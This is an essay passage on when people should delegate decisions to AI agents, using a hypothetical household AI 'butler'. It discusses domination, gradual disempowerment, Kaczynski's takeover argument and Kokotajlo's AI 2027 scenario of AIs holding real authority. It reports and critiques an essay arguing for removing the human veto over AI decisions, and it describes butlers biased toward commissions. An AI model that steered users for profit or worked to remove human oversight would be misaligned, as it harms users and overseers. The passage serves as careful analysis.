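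European law helps with some of this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can usually get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and take it to a competitor. Regulators count data that a company collects by observing how someone uses its service as provided data, but not the conclusions the company draws from it. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected devices a right to the data their devices generate, but it also excludes inferences. If Gwen lived in Europe, she could take her order history with her, but perhaps not the butler's conclusion that Owen eats peppers only when they are chopped small. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, though many states give people the right to a copy of some of their data.

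Open standards should make it easier to connect a new butler to Gwen's calendar and shops. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in 2024, connects AI models to outside data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers communicate. But neither standard requires the old butler to hand over its information about her. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that these standards also don't restrict the commercial use of data or require loyalty to the user.

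Neither laws nor standards can restore a lost skill or habit. Gwen can limit those losses only by continuing to practise some of the tasks herself. The accounts are easier to deal with, because she can keep them in her own name and give the butler separate access that she can cancel.

### Power that is never used

Suppose the provider never takes advantage of Gwen's position. It accepts no commissions, the bias stays at zero, and she is happy. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say she may still have been wronged.

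Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds on the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave can act only as long as the master allows it. *Domination* is being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. Interference includes removing or misrepresenting an option. In Pettit's example, a worker whose employer could fire them for speaking about politics, but chooses not to, can speak only with the employer's permission.

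Not every such power is a serious wrong. Pettit is concerned with choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. People need enough protection in these choices to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A butler might threaten Gwen's freedom if it could hide a job offer or block her money, but not if it could only switch her brand of yoghurt. At step 2, she can escape its power by going to the shop. By step 6, giving it up is so hard that her right to dismiss it gives her little protection.

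Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's earlier work to machines far more intelligent than people. Sparrow argues that even a kind machine would make people its pets, because they would depend on its continued kindness. In Sparrow's view, they would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests. But according to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Professor Luck argues that a friendly super-AI need not leave people less free if it tries to give them as much freedom as possible. Sparrow's argument still applies if people have no way to stop the AI when it changes its mind.

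Gwen's butler is much less powerful, and it may not have a mind that could change. She also depends on her boiler, but the boiler is not her master because it has no will of its own. Pettit's definition supports this objection because it requires a dominator to be an agent that knows it has the power to interfere.

The provider does have a will, however. Pettit allows a dominator to be a group, so a company can be one. The provider can change the butler's behaviour overnight with a software update. It may never have heard of Gwen, but it knows it has this power over all its customers, which seems to be enough. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related argument about technology companies, whose algorithms can influence people who have little control over them.

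Pettit's paper is a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is being made another person's inferior. On his view, a company could not make Gwen its inferior, because only individual people can stand in that relation. But he accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, and that would be Gwen's complaint.

The reply about the provider would not apply to every butler. Kapoor and colleagues propose *agent advocates*, which would act only for their users and could run on hardware at home. If Gwen had one that nobody else could alter, no company would dominate her through it. But depending on it could still harm her, because she might forget how to manage her money and be unable to correct the butler if it made bad decisions.

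Most owners will probably use a company's butler, so the law may have to limit the company's power. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a *duty of loyalty* for companies that build or run AI agents, starting in regulated fields such as health and finance. Companies would have to disclose commissions and could not steer users towards their partners in ways that seriously harm users' interests. They would also need the user's consent before taking certain high-stakes actions or using the data for anything beyond the task. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is not enough, and the weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment supports this view.

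In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would ban agents from benefiting at their users' expense. It was still a discussion draft in August. A law like this could reduce the butler's bias, but Gwen would still find the butler about as hard to dismiss. She would also struggle to enforce the law alone, because she would rarely notice the butler steering her and would lose only a little each time.

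## When a whole society delegates

A law could make Gwen's butler more loyal, and a competitor could offer her a different one. She could also do without a butler and still shop, phone the dentist and visit the bank, because other people do these things too. She may lose that option once every household has a butler.

### When every household has one

A bank keeps staff at the counter because enough customers come in. If most customers send a butler instead, the bank saves money by closing the counter, and the remaining customers then need a butler too. Online banking has had a similar effect. British banks and building societies have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, leaving people who can't or won't bank online to travel further or ask a relative for help. Since 2024, the country's financial regulator has required banks to fill serious gaps in access to cash. So a society can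 keep human alternatives open, but somebody has to pay for services that few people use.

How hard it would be for Gwen to stop relying on machines therefore depends on her neighbours as well as on her own habits. It can become harder even in a year when she has delegated nothing new.

People who don't delegate may also fall behind. Suppose 100 families want the ten early appointments that a dentist releases at midnight. Without AI butlers, each family has a 10% chance. The first family to buy a butler that books within a second is almost certain to get an appointment. Once all 100 families have butlers, each is back to a 10% chance, but a family that gives up its butler has almost no chance. Every family had a good reason to buy a butler, but the average wait to see the dentist is no shorter than before.

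The pressure to delegate is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of places, such as appointments, houses or jobs. Much of what a butler does, such as helping Gwen lower her blood pressure, doesn't leave anyone else worse off.

Widespread delegation also changes the effect of breakdowns. Suppose a million households each have a butler that fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, between 900 and 1,100 butlers are down on almost every day, and banks and neighbours can help that many households. If all the butlers run the same software and fail together, the average is the same, but about one day in a thousand all million households need help at once. Gwen's chance of a breakdown, p, hasn't changed, but her loss, L, has grown because the accountant she would have phoned now has thousands of other callers, so she has more reason to stay in practice.

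On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Some airport staff handwrote boarding passes, which is possible only while staff still know how to do it.

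AI butlers could also do damage together while each is working normally. If a million of them rated the same fund as too risky one morning and sold it, the price would crash, even though each sale might be sensible on its own. Buying butlers from different suppliers would help only if those suppliers didn't all build on the same few AI models.

### Warnings since 1863

Worries about this kind of dependence are older than computers. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, at least while they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he also imagined a time when machines would reproduce without help. He called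 for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was no longer possible, people's servitude had already begun.

In 1865 Samuel Butler described machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. But by 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, he feared that they exploited people's preference for material comfort and might leave human bodies to degenerate.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a global Machine meets all their bodily needs. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine until the apparatus breaks down, and by then nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to fix it. The people who depend on it die together, while a few others survive on the surface.

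The best-known later version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Some readers seized on the quotation, although Joy was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves destructively, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). The argument in the passage runs as follows:

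1. People will let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines get better results.
2. The decisions needed to keep society running will eventually become too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. People will then be so dependent on the machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
4. At that point the machines will be in effective control.

Kaczynski's crimes don't make the argument wrong, but each premise claims a lot.

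People sometimes keep a decision that a machine would make better. In the experiments on choice, participants gave up money to keep control. But competition may override that preference. A company that insists on slower human decisions may go out of business, while a household that does so usually loses only some time and money. The first premise is therefore more plausible for companies than for households.

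Nobody today understands the whole of a national power grid, but it works because many people each understand a part. The second premise therefore has to mean that no group of people could make the decisions well, even with machines explaining the options. Speed may be a bigger obstacle than complexity, since engineers might need a month to work out a decision that the grid needs within a second.

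Even if the third premise is true, machines wouldn't necessarily be in control. A country depends on its power grid much as Gwen depends on her boiler, but neither the grid nor the boiler is in control. People could also replace one system at a time instead of turning everything off at once, much as Gwen could switch to a rival butler. They would be trapped only if every replacement had the same fault, or if they could no longer tell a good replacement from a bad one.

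The passage also leaves something unexplained. If the machines get such good results, it isn't clear why people should end up worse off.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation close to Samuel Butler's idea that machines would be kind while they needed people. It requires no machine that seeks power and no sudden jump in ability. The argument has six steps:

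1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so neglecting people has a cost.
3. As machines take over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
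4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, machines will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events. Eventually they might be unable to feed themselves.

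Gwen's job shows how the two kinds of influence differ. Her hospital treats its radiographers fairly well partly because the law requires it and partly because it can't take X-rays without them. If machines took the X-rays, the law would still apply, but the radiographers could no longer stop the X-rays by striking. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work than one funded by taxes on wages.

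The economy works in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing something useful, and their money makes it worthwhile to grow and ship it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In a made-up example, people control all of an economy worth 100, which then grows to 1,000 while their income doubles to 200. They are twice as rich but now control only a fifth of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

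The change could begin before the machines are ready. If Gwen expects AI to do everyone's accounts by the time Owen is grown, she has less reason to have him learn bookkeeping. With fewer bookkeepers, people will need the machines more. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*.

### How strong the argument is

States look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. This counts against the second step, but not decisively, because pensioners vote and have relatives who work. Oil-rich states are a better test because their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. Several are autocracies that give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway has stayed democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found its oil in 1969. The comparison is rough, since oil states still need soldiers, doctors and officials,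 but it suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for workers if people build them first.

Loyal machines might also prevent the problem. If everyone had an agent that acted only for them, and a share of the profits from AI, people could keep their influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough. In the example of the dentist's appointments, all 100 butlers serve their families faithfully, and the families still can't stop using them. But loyal butlers could help the families agree on a fairer booking system, which people often don't manage because negotiating takes so long.

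Kulveit and colleagues argue that past recoveries from tyranny don't show that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Even the worst regimes, they say, relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that machines could remove. They also think that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the voters and governments who might otherwise stop them. This makes recovery harder, but it doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent, and that claim is the least secure part of the argument.

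A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But data centres need reliable power, stable governments and customers with money, and all three might suffer if institutions decayed. AI progress could then stall before people permanently lost control, though the stall itself might do a lot of harm.

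### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

It is hard to say when a society has handed over control, partly because the phrase covers two things. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, proposed separating them. People hand over *trust* when an AI could seriously harm them if it chose to, so they are relying on it not to. They hand over *decisions* when an AI makes the choices, or when a person officially approves them but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends.

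Gwen could trust the butler with her bank passwords but still order every payment herself, which would leave the decisions with her. She could also let it choose every dinner while trusting it with very little, if it could spend only $150 a week and had no other access.

Kokotajlo's larger-scale example is a committee in *AI 2027* that is formally in charge of an army of superintelligent AIs. Each time the committee has objected, the AIs have patiently explained why it was wrong, and it has come to agree. When the AIs negotiate a treaty with China, the committee raises no objection. It has formal authority over the treaty, as Gwen does over her shopping list, but the AIs have real authority.

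Handing over trust requires different evidence from handing over decisions. For example, a charity's chief executive might never lie and always obey orders, yet have a much greater appetite for risk than the board. The board could safely trust this person with the bank account and still regret leaving the strategy to them. Kokotajlo expects AI developers to hand over trust too early, while the AIs may still be dangerous, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly causes delay. He isn't confident of this, and accepts that keeping the decisions for longer might be reasonable.

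It is hard to say at what point delegating to AIs becomes trusting them. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, but few shareholders would say they had placed their trust in the employees. The employees want different things, watch one another and have jobs to lose. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much oversight remains and whether the AIs are independent of one another. Independence matters because a million copies of one AI could act together far more easily than a million employees.

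### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs, because AIs could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. Almost all past societies accepted practices that now seem monstrous, such as torture and systematic oppression, so it would be surprising if ours had made no serious moral errors.

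The AIs would have to be *reflective*, meaning that they would change their values in response to good moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is as worried about an AI that permanently fixed today's values as most people would be about one that had fixed those of ancient Egypt. Before handing over most critical decisions, people should look for:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims
- real skill in moral philosophy
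- a willingness to keep revising their values
- preferences that are otherwise stable and consistent, which current models lack
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a good record with lower stakes, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog does not think this would wrongly deprive people of a say. People already leave most political decisions to representatives, and they could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. Most future minds may also be digital, and humans might ignore their interests. The argument depends heavily on this last point, but nobody knows whether digital minds can have experiences. The comparison with representatives is also incomplete, because voters can remove a representative at the next election.

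On this view, keeping a human veto would be a mistake, like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas people disagree about how much the suffering of wild animals matters, one of the essay's examples, and no final result will show who was right. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject the AIs' most radical moral advice, and treats this as a reason to remove the veto. It is also a reason to keep one, because people would also reject advice from an AI with subtly wrong values.

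### Taking decisions back

Bentham's Bulldog recommends making an early handover reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, and asks why starting with AIs in charge should be riskier than starting with humans. One answer is that people may lose the ability to take back control. Gwen fell out of practice when the butler ran her accounts, and the same could happen to a government.

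Parliaments, courts and ministries could keep their formal roles while the people in them forgot how to do the work. Even if officials still reviewed the AIs' proposals, they wouldn't be practising how to think of the options, choose under pressure and carry the choice through. They may well hand the hardest decisions to the AIs first, because those take the most effort, but making such decisions is how officials developed their judgement.

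Like Gwen, officials might not notice the loss. Their reviews might sound competent for years after they stopped being able to produce the plans themselves. If the AIs performed well, no failure would expose the problem, and keeping trained people in reserve would look like a waste of money. A society that wanted to be able to take decisions back would therefore have to pay for human practice even when it seemed unnecessary.

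The US Naval Academy set a small precedent in 2015 when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped in 2006. It did so partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. A ministry could similarly work out one real budget a year without AI. That would preserve some skills, but a crisis in which decisions have to be made within seconds is much harder to rehearse.

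AIs that cared about people might hand some decisions back without being asked. In John W. Campbell's 1935 story *The Machine*, which Taylor and Dorin summarise, a machine looks after a people so completely that they forget how to look after themselves. It then leaves their planet so that they can learn again. A society could hardly rely on this, since it would need a machine willing to leave and people able to survive without it.

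### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming disempowered, mentally weaker or less able to shape a fulfilling life.

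This risk was outside the top five for severity, which included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. It was also outside the top five when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. But the experts who rated it gave it roughly a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

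These figures are expert opinion, and experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than others. But the method probably understated this risk in some ways. Five years is a short time for a gradual process. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to civil rights, but had no separate entry for lost skills or for people losing control of their own lives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from an attack than from slow social change. A related risk, overreliance on AI, ranked only 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' main concerns.

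For most of the 24 risks, the experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and assigned the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Gwen can keep doing her own bookkeeping, but she can't keep the bank's counter open or make sure her neighbours' butlers run on different software.

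## Tests for drawing the line, applied to the butler

Gwen can decide what her own butler does, but not how her neighbours' butlers work. She needs a way to tell which tasks she can safely hand over and which she should keep. People have proposed at least eight tests for this. Each has a sensible reason behind it but gives the wrong answer in some ordinary case.

### Stakes, personal matters and second chances

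The simplest test is to delegate small matters and keep large ones, because mistakes in large ones do more damage. This works well for many payments. Gwen can let the butler buy rice without asking her but review a $5,000 transfer before it goes out.

Kozlovski first tries this test, which puts toothpaste and lunch on one side of the line and where to live and whom to marry on the other. He rejects it because machines already make some high-stakes decisions, including whether to grant a bank loan. The fact that banks use software this way doesn't prove that they should, but other cases support him. A car's airbag system decides within a fraction of a second whether to fire. The driver's life may depend on that decision, and no driver could make it in time. The test also fails for small matters. The wording of a birthday message to Carys matters little, yet Gwen has good reason to write it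 herself.

Another test is to keep personal matters and delegate impersonal ones, since nobody else has to live Gwen's life. This sensibly leaves Gwen to decide how to tell Owen that she may marry Martin. But her blood pressure is personal too, and the butler's low-salt dinners improved it. Kozlovski argues that a better answer is worth having even on a personal matter, and points out that impersonal questions don't always have a correct answer for a machine to find. A health service may have to choose between treating the patients who are worst off and those who would benefit most, and people can reasonably disagree about which is right.

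His argument works against the test as a general rule, but being personal sometimes matters. Some acts, such as a best man's speech, lose their value when somebody else performs them.

A third test is whether errors can be undone. If they can, Gwen can try delegating and learn from the results. She might let the butler switch her electricity supplier, since she can switch back, but not sell her house. This test also has exceptions. Throwing away mouldy bread is irreversible, but the butler doesn't need approval for it. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a job offer lapses before Gwen answers. And small reversible choices can add up to something permanent. If the butler makes dinner every night, Owen may finish childhood without having learned to cook, even though Gwen could have taken back the cooking on any of those nights.

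### Checking, taking back and loyalty

Mistakes in the butler's work can be corrected if someone checks it, so the test should be whether someone independent can check the result, and whether anyone actually does. Gwen can easily check a dentist's appointment herself by looking at the calendar. She can't check the work of the engineer who services her boiler, but she would be foolish to service it herself, so she relies on the engineer's licence and on inspectors who understand boilers. Even a perfect check may miss what matters, though. Gwen could read every word of a condolence letter that the butler had written to a colleague, and the colleague would still not have received Gwen's own words.

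She could also ask whether she would be able to take the task back for a month. This test comes closest to separating delegation from dependence, because it shows how hard it would be to stop relying on the butler as well as whether she has lost any skill. It correctly identifies the household bills as a case of dependence, since after six years with the butler she can't say what is due on Friday.

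Taken literally, though, the test is too strict. A disabled person who directs an assistant to dress her can't take the task back, but she could hire another assistant. The test should therefore allow Gwen to use other help, as long as she could find and direct it. A month may also be the wrong length. If Gwen takes over her finances only for February, she may never find out that she has forgotten how to file a tax return.

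A further test is whether the butler's interests match Gwen's. If its seller earns a commission on expensive groceries, she has reason to limit what it can buy. Under the economists' rule for delegation, though, a small conflict of interest may be worth accepting. Even perfect loyalty isn't enough, because a loyal company can still close, and a devoted father who makes every decision for his adult son may leave him unable to run a household.

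### Identity and approval

Some choices express who a person is, and Gwen may want to keep those. This test fits hard choices, where the considerations don't settle the matter and she has to commit to one option. It explains why she should decide about Martin herself, even if the butler predicts her answer correctly.

However, the test would allow her to hand over the management of her whole pension, since few people consider their choice of index funds part of who they are. She could then lose control of her money. The test can also be too restrictive, because handing over a choice may itself express who someone is. A nun who takes a vow of obedience lets her superior decide where she lives and what work she does, but taking the vow may express who she is more than any job she could have picked.

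The last of the eight tests, suggested by the nun's case, is whether the owner approves of the arrangement on reflection. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Similarly, someone may ask a butler about every meal and hate doing so, while the nun may endorse her obedience completely. This test distinguishes them without requiring anyone else to judge how they should live.

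However, a dependent person may approve of her dependence. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such cases to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. By year six, Gwen may say she never cared about managing money, partly because she would now find it hard. She may also be judging an arrangement she no longer understands, using information the butler selected.

Danaher gives people's own judgement more weight. He says people often predict badly what will make them happy, but nobody else can overrule their judgement of whether something *has* made them happy. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle Gwen's case, because she can know she is happy without knowing whether she would have been happier in the other city or could still manage alone.

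One reply is to look at how Gwen came to approve. The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process that formed her desires if she had paid attention to it. Suppose that on the day Gwen bought the butler, she could have watched the next six years. She would probably have objected to losing track of her accounts. But she might also have objected to the low-salt dinners, which she now enjoys, so her first-day view isn't always the wiser one.

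Dismissing what contented people say is also risky. Disabled people have long had to deal with experts who thought they knew better than disabled people themselves what a good life was. Gwen could reasonably resent a neighbour who told her that her happiness didn't count because she had a butler.

A sensible compromise is to give Gwen's disapproval more weight than her approval. If she dislikes the arrangement even after six years of getting used to it, that is strong evidence against it. Her approval is weaker evidence in its favour, though it becomes stronger if she still approves after a month of doing the task another way. The trial has to last long enough for her to get past the first few frustrating days, or she may approve of the butler only because relearning the task is unpleasant.

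### Three published frameworks

One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, published in 2017, is on human control. As Conn quotes it, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen.

Gwen satisfies the first half of this principle at every step, because she agreed to each one. Joshua Greene, the psychologist who worried about delegating everything, found it unclear what would violate the principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision the systems make. He took it to mean that people should consciously decide which decisions to hand over. Gwen did that with the groceries, but she may not have done it with the birthday messages, which the butler began sending because it was already running her calendar.

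The second half is more useful. Conn points out that most people let an app choose the route but may not want their car to choose the destination. At step 5, Gwen already has the goal of paying what she owes, and the butler works out how to do it. At step 7, she asks the butler what her goal should be. The principle therefore separates those two steps, but it can't be used to detect that she is forgetting how to do things herself.

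Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher whom Conn interviewed, would let machines decide unless their decisions differed from those people would make with enough intelligence, information and time. He added that nobody knows how to identify such cases reliably, so Gwen can't use this as a household rule.

Danaher ends his paper with three principles that he calls a first draft. In them, he asks users to weigh risks against rewards and doesn't prohibit any task outright.

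- **Loss of ability.** If a task matters mainly for its results, and there is little risk of losing access to the assistant, a loss of skill may not be a problem. If the task is valuable in itself, or the risk of losing access is high, people should keep up their own ability.
- **Autonomy.** An assistant can weaken the link between a person's choice and the result, and can shape the options that the person sees. People should treat it with the same discernment as other influences on their choices, and not assume that they are helpless.
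- **Relationships.** People should avoid using an assistant where the value of an act lies in their conscious involvement. Where the value lies in the content or the effect, they can use one, provided they don't deceive anybody.

To apply the principle on autonomy, he suggests looking at how many options there are and who made the assistant. Users have little to fear if the number of options is overwhelming and they find the company acceptable. If there are few options and they find the company's motives abhorrent, they should probably not use the assistant. This test is surprisingly helpful at step 7. There are thousands of possible dinners and funds, so a machine that narrows them down is very useful to Gwen. But she can only accept the job in the other city or decline it, and marry Martin or not, so the butler has almost nothing to narrow down.

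The principles are less helpful when they conflict. Paying household bills matters only for its result, which favours delegation. But Gwen would be in serious trouble if she lost the butler, so she also has reason to keep up the skill. Danaher's wording allows her to delegate the task and still practise it.

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, offer a way to score the agent itself. They start from the example of an agent that manages someone's email and completes 95% of its tasks. It might also have read private messages, or done something irreversible without asking, and the 95% would not reveal either. Their Ethical Evaluation Framework for AI Agents covers five areas:

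| Area | Weight | Examples of what raters look for |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving autonomy | 25% | Stays within its task, asks for confirmation, allows interruption |
| Avoiding harm | 25% | Recognises indirect harm and irreversible actions |
| Transparency | 20% | Discloses its identity, admits uncertainty |
| Privacy | 15% | Uses no more data than it needs |
| Accountability | 15% | Keeps logs, acknowledges errors |

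Raters give the agent 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four or five criteria per area. They convert each area's points into a score out of 10, then take the weighted average of these scores. Suppose a butler is perfect except that it never asks for confirmation. Preserving autonomy has four criteria, so the butler gets 6 of the 8 points there, or 7.5 out of 10. Its overall score is 0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 10, or about 9.4. A butler that sends off Gwen's savings without asking could therefore get an excellent overall score, so she would do better to read the separate scores than the total.

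The butler could even score 10 at step 7, because it answered the question Gwen asked, stayed within its task and left the final decision to her. The framework rates how an agent behaves and doesn't measure what its owner can still do. It is also untested. Pallikala and Hariprasad report no results from using it, and say it would need revision if trained raters couldn't apply it consistently or if the areas overlapped too much.

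### Two lines the law already draws

A *power of attorney* is the closest legal parallel to Gwen's arrangement. One adult authorises another to act for them, often over money or property, and can cancel this authority while they have the mental capacity to do so. In *guardianship*, a court gives someone authority over a person it has found unable to manage some or all of their own affairs. That person can ask the court to end the arrangement but can't dismiss the guardian on their own. The helper may do the same work in both cases, such as paying bills and selling shares, but the two arrangements differ in who granted the authority and who can end it.

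The law uses capacity to decide which arrangement fits. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone with dementia may be able to choose dinner but not to sell a house. An unwise decision doesn't by itself prove a lack of capacity.

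This line protects people well against relatives who want to take over because they disapprove of how someone spends money, but it doesn't detect what has happened to Gwen. By year six she can't weigh up her investments, because she doesn't know what they are, but she has no impairment and could learn. No court would or should appoint a guardian for her. Yet she started out like someone who had granted a power of attorney and has gradually moved, without a hearing, towards the position of someone with a guardian.

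More than half of American states have adopted a model law under which an agent can give away a person's property or change who inherits it only if the power of attorney expressly grants that power. Gwen could similarly require a separate permission before the butler pays anyone new. The English act forbids anyone to consent to marriage on behalf of a person who lacks capacity, however well they know that person's wishes. That rule covers only consent, so it wouldn't have stopped Gwen's butler from giving advice.

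The European Union draws a different line in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People have a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, the right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the company, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

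The article tests both the stakes of a decision and human involvement in it. This works well when an online lender's software alone turns Gwen down for a mortgage, because she can ask for a person to review her case. It protects her much less from her own butler. If she lived in Dublin and the butler's maker moved her savings automatically, the company could point to her contract or her explicit consent. At step 7 the final decision is formally hers, so the article probably wouldn't apply.

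Courts and legislators have recognized that a human may be involved in name only. In a 2023 case about a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Britain has replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*. Gwen approved the shopping list 52 times without reading it, which wouldn't count as meaningful involvement by that standard, though the law doesn't regulate how she shops.

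The EU's current wording still applies, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the article from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early draft from the member states seemed to drop that change. But the June draft in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would still let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states agreed on their position in October, but negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament agrees on its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

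### Eight tests and seven steps

The table applies the eight tests to Gwen's house in year six. "Yes" means the test gives no reason to change the arrangement, "no" means it gives a strong reason, and "partly" falls in between. The table assumes the butler's maker earns commissions on food, insurance and investments, and gains when Gwen asks for more advice. The last row is a judgement about each step, and others might reasonably disagree.

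| Test | 1. Records food | 2. Orders food | 3. Plans meals | 4. Calendar, messages | 5. Pays bills | 6. Saves, invests | 7. Work, home, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes low? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Is it impersonal? | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can errors be undone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Can she check the result? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
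| Could she take it back for a month? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Do interests match? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Is it separate from who she is? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does she approve? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Verdict** | Delegate | Delegate with a cap | Delegate, but let Owen cook sometimes | Delegate bookings, write to family herself | Delegate, but practise | Delegate the trades, keep the plan | Ask for facts, decide herself |

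Gwen can't reach the verdicts by counting yeses, because a total wouldn't show which problems she has to fix. Steps 3, 4 and 5 each get four clear yeses, but their problems differ: meals are personal, some messages need her own attention, and she could no longer pay the bills without help.

The row on approval is the least informative because Gwen is content with everything, so she should not rely on that test alone.

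The stakes at step 5 support both delegating and staying in practice. Because a missed mortgage payment is serious, Gwen should give the job to the butler, who is more reliable, but she also has reason to keep the ability to do it herself. She can do both as long as delegating doesn't mean giving up all practice.

Step 6 contains a conflict. Gwen approves of the arrangement, and her savings have grown, but she couldn't manage them herself for a month. Her approval is a reason to leave the arrangement as it is, but if her ability to end it matters, she should relearn her accounts. Relearning is the safer choice because it takes only a few evenings. The same argument wouldn't justify making someone spend years learning to service a boiler.

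Step 7 shows why the ability to take a task back can't be the only test either. Nobody could stop Gwen from deciding about Martin tomorrow. She might be out of practice at big decisions, but she has no passwords to recover and no accounts to find. The strongest objection is that an answer from the butler can't replace her own commitment. But the question of identity gives no reason to worry about her pension. So Gwen needs at least these two tests, one for losing control of her affairs and one for the choices that are hers to make.

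### Changing the arrangement

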